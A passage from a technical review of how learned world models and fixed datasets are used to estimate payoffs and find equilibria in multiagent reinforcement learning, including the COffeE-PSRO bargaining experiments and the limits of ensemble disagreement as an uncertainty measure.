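A model with such errors can still be useful for training, mainly because training needs only short stretches of imagined play. To score a profile, the model has to predict a whole episode, starting each step from its own previous prediction, so the errors compound. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a bound on the error in the total reward. In this bound, the part due to errors in predicting the next state can grow with the square of the episode's length, while the part due to errors in predicting rewards grows in proportion to the length. Suppose that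 each step adds an error of 0.001 points to its own reward and to every later one. After 20 steps the total is off by 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 0.21 points, and after 100 steps by 5.05 points, about 24 times as much.

*Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) measures how a learned model's prediction errors grow in simulated tasks where a jet of fluid moves balls with a radius of 50 millimetres. The predicted positions are off by 2 to 6 millimetres over the 16 steps that policies train on, and by 8 to 19 millimetres after 32 steps. The later errors don't affect training, because a separate network estimates the rewards after step 16. They would affect a payoff estimate made by playing out the whole episode in the model.

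Real play also corrects what a policy learns in the model. In Smith and Wellman's experiment, the policy's return in the model was quite different from its return in the real game, because imagined episodes drifted into situations that can't really occur. What the policy learned was still a good starting point, and training in the real game fixed the rest, whereas a payoff estimated only from the model gets no such correction.

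Profiles in a payoff table are also often unlike the model's training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined MuZero, a system that plays games such as Go and chess by planning with a learned model. They found that the model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and that it got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero works despite this because its search favours actions that its own policy would choose, and the model is more accurate for those actions. A PSRO payoff table, however, pairs every new policy with old ones it may rarely have played against in training, and confirming an equilibrium requires payoffs for strategies that no player uses in that equilibrium.

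### When the errors cancel

The more recent *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that a world model can rank policies correctly even if its payoff estimates are poor, because errors that the policies share cancel out when their scores are compared. Ariq and Ahmad scored 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, one that runs and one that walks, over 500 steps inside a world model and compared the ranking with one from real episodes. The model put about 98% of pairs in the right order for the running robot and 90% for the walking one.

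This is much more encouraging than the result in Harvest, but it involves a single player, and the policies came from the same project as the world model's training data. Good rankings might be enough to find a pure equilibrium, as they were for Krupa and Bemporad, but finding a mixed equilibrium also depends on the sizes of the payoff differences.

Choosing the best policy is also harder than ranking pairs, because the model often overrates the policy it scores highest. For the walking robot, the loss from choosing the policy with the highest predicted score rose from 0.047 to 0.083, on a scale normalised by Ariq and Ahmad, as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. A solver makes the same kind of choice each time it looks for a player's best deviation.

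PSRO makes this worse by training each new policy to do well against the current solution. If that training happens only inside the world model, the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors. Ariq and Ahmad continued training ten policies per robot inside a fixed world model. The original policies' real returns ranged from 40 to 116 for the running robot and from 24 to 171 for the walking one. After the extra training, they fell by an average of 22 and 29 points respectively. The model's ranking also got worse, with 30% and 20% of pairs in the wrong order. Its predicted returns didn't rise on average, so the policies weren't simply exploiting errors in their favour.

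They also tried to correct the model's scores with a few real episodes. Compared with a method that used only real episodes, this saved no episodes for the running robot and about a quarter of them for the walking one. They had hoped to halve the number. Starting two policies from the same situation didn't make the model's errors for them more alike, because their paths soon diverged.

The errors in robot world models often don't cancel when two policies are compared. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares versions of a robot policy at different stages of training and finds that two world models overestimate how often the robot succeeds, especially for the weaker versions. If a weak policy's success rate is 20% but the model estimates 60%, and a strong policy's is 70% but the model estimates 80%, then switching to the strong policy gains 50 points but appears to gain only 20, so the model understates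 the incentive to deviate. The overestimates may come from training mainly on successful demonstrations, which teach a model little about how a policy fails. The paper's own model, trained to match the physics more closely, agrees better with the simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) finds that training a model on longer sequences of its own predictions also improves its ranking of policies, although it still makes the tasks look too easy.

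None of these experiments fills a payoff table for a game. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) use a group of learned models to fill one, but for a bargaining game that lasts at most ten turns, so errors have little time to compound.

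## Solving a bargaining game from a fixed dataset

Nguyen and Wellman use learned models because they assume the analyst has no simulator, only a fixed set of recorded games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, give the example of a table-tennis player who is preparing to face a new opponent and can watch the opponent's past matches but not arrange test matches. Without a simulator, the analyst cannot do a confirmation run, and the recorded games are seldom a substitute for one.

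### One unrecorded payoff

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show the difficulty with a tiny zero-sum game. The row player wins the amount in the table and the column player loses it. The dataset has arbitrarily many plays of three cells and none of the fourth.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | unrecorded | 0.75 |

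If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1, because the row player would get 0 by switching and the column player would lose 0.50 instead of 0.25. If the missing payoff is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 against column 2. The records are identical in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two games. Cui and Du proved that, with any method and any amount of data, the two players' regrets add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

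In both games the dataset includes the equilibrium but lacks the payoff of one deviation from it. A single decision-maker can learn the best policy from data that cover only that policy, but in a game the data must also cover every profile in which one player deviates from the equilibrium and the other keeps to it. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration. When it holds, their method's total regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded games. When even one deviation is missing, every method fails on some game, although an analyst who knows more about the game may be able to infer the missing payoff.

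Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that the condition is circular, because an analyst has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover it. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the theory to zero-sum games with private information and finds that the necessary data depend on what each player knows. Bargaining also involves private information but isn't zero-sum, so neither result applies directly.

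The recorded payoffs can still rule out a candidate equilibrium. In the example, row 1 against column 2 isn't an equilibrium, because the payoffs show that both players would gain by switching. Nguyen and Wellman therefore try to select, from the profiles that look like equilibria in a learned model, the one most likely to have low regret in the true game.

### How COffeE-PSRO works

In the bargaining game, two players divide a pool of five to seven items of three types. Each player has private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and a deal loses 1% of its value with each round. If they haven't agreed after ten turns, both get nothing. A player who took the whole pool would earn about 17 points on average.

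Their method is called COffeE-PSRO, for Conservative Offline Exploration in PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Train four dynamics models on the recorded games. Each has its own neural networks, which predict how a move changes the state of the game and what both players earn.
2. Run PSRO with the average of the four models in place of the simulator.
3. While training each new policy, subtract a penalty from its reward wherever the models disagree about payoffs.
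4. In a fraction of the training episodes, ignore the reward and train the policy only to keep disagreement low against an opponent who moves at random.
5. Solve each round's payoff table pessimistically, and stop after 40 iterations.

By the end, the pool has 41 policies and the table has 861 pairings. At 1,000 games per pairing, filling the table takes 861,000 games inside the models, which are based on at most 2,000 real games.

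Like RWPS, COffeE-PSRO treats disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty. If $R_i^j$ is the reward that model $j$ predicts for player $i$ after a move, the disagreement is the largest gap between any two models,

$$\rho=\max_{j,k}\sum_i\left|R_i^j-R_i^k\right|,$$

and the policy trains on its average predicted reward minus $\lambda\rho$. Nguyen and Wellman set $\lambda$ to 4. Suppose that accepting an unfamiliar offer has a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1, while accepting a familiar one has a predicted reward of 6 and a disagreement of 0.2. The penalised rewards are 4 and 5.2, so the policy learns to prefer the familiar offer.

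This penalty discourages a policy from reaching situations that the data covers poorly when it plays its current opponents. But an equilibrium also depends on what would happen if an opponent deviated, which step 4 addresses. A policy that keeps disagreement between the models low against random moves leads to situations that the data covers well whatever the opponent does. At first a fifth of the episodes are used for this, and the share falls to zero over the first ten iterations.

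The solver in step 5, robust replicator dynamics or R2D, aims for a mixture with low worst-case regret. It takes the highest and lowest payoffs that the four models predict and treats them as bounds. If a candidate's payoff lies between 5.9 and 6.1 and its best deviation's between 4 and 9, the pessimistic regret is 9 − 5.9 = 3.1. Let $\overline u(k)$ and $\underline u(k)$ be the bounds for policy $k$ against the opponent's current mixture, and $\underline u(\sigma)$ the lower bound for the player's own mixture. R2D changes the probability $\sigma_k$ by

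$$\sigma_k\Big(\big[\overline u(k)-\underline u(\sigma)\big]-\big[\max_{j\ne k}\overline u(j)-\underline u(k)\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the most the player might gain by moving to policy $k$, and the second is the most the player might regret choosing it. The penalties, not this rule, steer the player away from uncertain policies. Under the rule alone, if one policy's payoff lies between 5.9 and 6.1 and another's between 4 and 8, the second bracket is 2.1 for both, but the first bracket is larger for the more uncertain policy, which therefore gains probability at the other's expense. Like ordinary replicator dynamics, R2D has no convergence guarantee.

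### Imitation and matrix completion

Li and colleagues had already replaced the simulator with a learned model, without penalizing uncertainty. They train one model of the environment for all players and run an ordinary equilibrium solver on it. Because the model can be badly wrong where data are missing, they also train a policy to imitate the recorded play (behaviour cloning) and mix it with the solver's policy.

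In tests on two small poker games, imitation did well on records of equilibrium play and badly on records of random play. The model-based policy did well on random play, which covers more of the game. The mixture beat both, largely because of how its weight was chosen. Li and colleagues tried 11 weights from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the lowest regret in the real game. Weights of 0 and 1 give each policy alone, so the mixture can't do worse than either. Choosing the weight this way also requires access to the real game, which the offline setting rules out.

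Li and colleagues prove that their model-based method converges if the data cover every action in every state, a much stronger condition than unilateral concentration. They argue that model-free methods can't solve the problem. Chen, Xie and colleagues, in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, have since proposed a model-free method that learns directly from reweighted records.

Another approach starts from a fixed payoff table that covers only some profiles, instead of from recorded moves. According to Nguyen and Wellman, the COPSRO method of Shao and colleagues (2025) completes the table with a low-rank model and selects an equilibrium using conservative critics, which are value estimates that err on the low side where data are thin. *Matrix Estimation For Offline Reinforcement Learning With Low-rank Structure* shows that, for a single decision-maker, low-rank structure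 can make up for some missing coverage.

How much this helps in a game depends on whether the payoffs really have the assumed structure. In the two-by-two table, a rank-1 completion requires the rows to be proportional, so the missing payoff would be 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 0.375. The equilibrium of the completed table is then row 2 against column 1, the one profile missing from the dataset. If the true payoff there is either 0 or 1, one of the players can gain 0.25 by switching. No method can guarantee less regret than this, but in the completed table the regret is zero.

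### The bargaining experiments

Nguyen and Wellman tested COffeE-PSRO on datasets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 recorded games. In half of the datasets the players moved at random, and in the other half they followed one of five equilibria that ordinary PSRO had found with the simulator. Each result is the average of ten trials with separate datasets.

The researchers did use the real game to measure regret. In it, they trained best responses to the profiles from the last 20 iterations, then took the best deviation among these responses and the offline policies. The table gives the sum of both players' regrets. "Penalties" refers to steps 3 and 4. Every method used ordinary replicator dynamics to compute the final mixture.

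| Recorded games | Model only | Model and imitation | Model and penalties | Model and R2D | COffeE-PSRO (penalties and R2D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, near-equilibrium | 2.38 | 2.82 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.02 |
| 1,000, near-equilibrium | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| 2,000, near-equilibrium | 1.40 | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 500, random | 5.09 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| 1,000, random | 3.74 | 2.96 | 2.64 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
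| 2,000, random | 3.28 | 2.83 | 3.15 | 2.24 | 1.66 |

COffeE-PSRO had lower regret than the model alone on all six datasets. Nguyen and Wellman report P-values between 0.02 and 0.04 for four of these differences, and 0.06 and 0.29 for the two smaller near-equilibrium datasets. Their tests appear to be one-sided, because the P-value is above 0.5 wherever the other method did better. Two-sided tests would double the P-values, leaving only the result for 2,000 random games below 0.05.

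The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. The P-value is 0.01 on all three near-equilibrium datasets and with 2,000 random games. With 1,000 random games it is 0.08, and with 500 the imitation method has lower regret. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that a method can't learn where to be cautious from so little data, so a crude rule does as well or better.

Imitation did badly on near-equilibrium records because strategies from the five equilibria work poorly against one another. Suppose everybody keeps left in half of the recorded drives and right in the other half. Both conventions are equilibria, but two drivers who independently imitate the records will collide half the time.

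Neither new component reliably lowered regret alone. The penalties lowered it on every random dataset but raised it on every near-equilibrium one, and R2D lowered it on four of the six datasets. Together they gave the lowest regret of the four model-based versions without imitation on every dataset except 500 random games, where the penalties alone gave regret 0.03 lower. The penalties may help R2D by keeping the pool where the models' bounds are informative, which R2D needs. Using R2D for the final mixture as well lowered COffeE-PSRO's regret on five datasets, including from 0.88 to 0.64 on the largest near-equilibrium one.

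The tabulated tuning runs varied the initial share of step-4 episodes only from 0.1 to 0.3, so they can't show what that step adds to the plain penalty. Nguyen and Wellman also chose the settings by measuring regret in the real game, on 1,000 random games, and used the same settings for the other datasets. An analyst without a simulator couldn't choose them this way, and a poor choice can leave regret higher than with no penalties. With $\lambda$ at 6 instead of 4 and R2D as the solver, regret was between 3.43 and 3.75, compared with 3.25 for the model without penalties. Nguyen and Wellman say it's unclear whether the same settings would work for a game with a different payoff scale.

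### When all the models agree and are wrong

In the bargaining runs, policies that led to more disagreement between the models also had larger payoff errors, as the method assumes. Single-agent studies also support this assumption. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the variance of an ensemble's predictions followed the true model error more closely than other measures of uncertainty did. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disagreement was 13 times larger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones for one simulated robot, and four times larger for another.

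But models that share a wrong assumption can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose four models all predict the payoffs in the two-by-two table as a row effect plus a column effect. All four fit the three recorded cells and predict 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the missing one, whatever their random starting weights. Their disagreement is zero, but their error is 0.50 whether the true payoff is 0 or 1.

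Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a physical example of this. They trained three models to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. Prediction error rose by a factor of 2.8, while disagreement between the models fell by 23%. The models had learned not to use the block's response to earlier pushes, so none of them detected the change. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to fix this. The bargaining case is easier in one respect, because the rules never change and an unusual offer is part of the models' input.

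Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the disagreement penalty of a published model of a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the ensemble's members ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, when about 68% should be. One cause was that every member continued from the ensemble's average prediction, so the members never drifted apart. When each continued from its own prediction, the share rose to 33%.

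Errors of scale matter little for the penalty in step 3, since a larger $\lambda$ can correct a constant factor. They matter more for R2D, which treats the range of predictions as bounds on the true payoffs. As Nguyen and Wellman write the formula, the four models also score the same imagined games, so the range omits any disagreement about how the game would unfold. If the range is too narrow, a candidate's pessimistic regret will be too low.

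A method can also return no answer when the records don't support one. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, choose among payoff models by testing them on one-player deviations instead of on held-out recorded play. Suppose two players each independently take a certain action in 10% of recorded games, and a model is wrong only when both take it. Both take it in 1% of the records, but in 10% of games if one player switches to always taking it, so ordinary validation understates the model's average squared error after the switch by a factor of ten. If the records never contain the action, Wang and colleagues prove that no test of the value of switching to it can beat chance in the worst case.

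The method abstains when coverage is missing. In tests on small games, it abstained in all 61,440 cases with missing coverage and gave an answer in 92% of the 184,320 others. It also returns an upper bound on what a player could gain by deviating. The median bound was 0.27 on payoffs between 0 and 1, and the true gain was typically about 28% of the bound. The method needs to know how often the recorded players chose each action, which an analyst with old negotiation logs may not know.

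### Does pessimism just reproduce the recorded play?

Stronger penalties made the bargaining payoffs more accurate but did not lower regret. Nguyen and Wellman found the lowest regret at moderate settings, and conclude that too much caution keeps the method from finding valuable strategies. A pool of strategies that stays close to the recorded data may also lack those that would expose a bad equilibrium.

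The result also depends on whether the method is pessimistic about payoffs or about regret. In the two-by-two game, suppose that each player assumes the worst about the missing payoff. The row player assumes a 0 and chooses row 1, and the column player assumes a 1 and chooses column 2. This profile is recorded in the data, but in both games each player could gain 0.25 by switching. Minimising worst-case regret instead can lead to row 2 against column 1, where the regrets add up to 0.25 instead of 0.50. R2D aims to minimise regret, so in principle it should favour the recorded profile less, but the penalties in training still pull it towards the data.

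*Constrained Exploitability Descent* partly supports staying close to the data. This constraint can worsen the solution for a single decision-maker, whose best policy may be pure, but it does less harm in adversarial games, where the equilibrium may be mixed. The theory covers only two-player zero-sum games and assumes full data coverage, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of bargaining.

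Chen and Zhang drop pessimism and penalize each player for departing from a known reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy divided by a parameter $\eta$. The data then have to cover only deviations from the reference by one player at a time, and an analyst can check whether they do. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) takes a similar approach to zero-sum games and notes that the uncertainty terms in pessimistic methods often need tuning.

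The guarantee applies to the game with the added penalty, and an equilibrium of that game may have regret in the original one. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\eta=5$, the penalty for always playing an action that the reference plays 10% of the time is $\ln(10)/5\approx0.46$, so a player could gain almost that much in the original game by switching from the solution to that action. A larger $\eta$ reduces this distortion, but the error bound contains the factor $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ players. With two players, that factor is about 7 at $\eta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\eta=5$.
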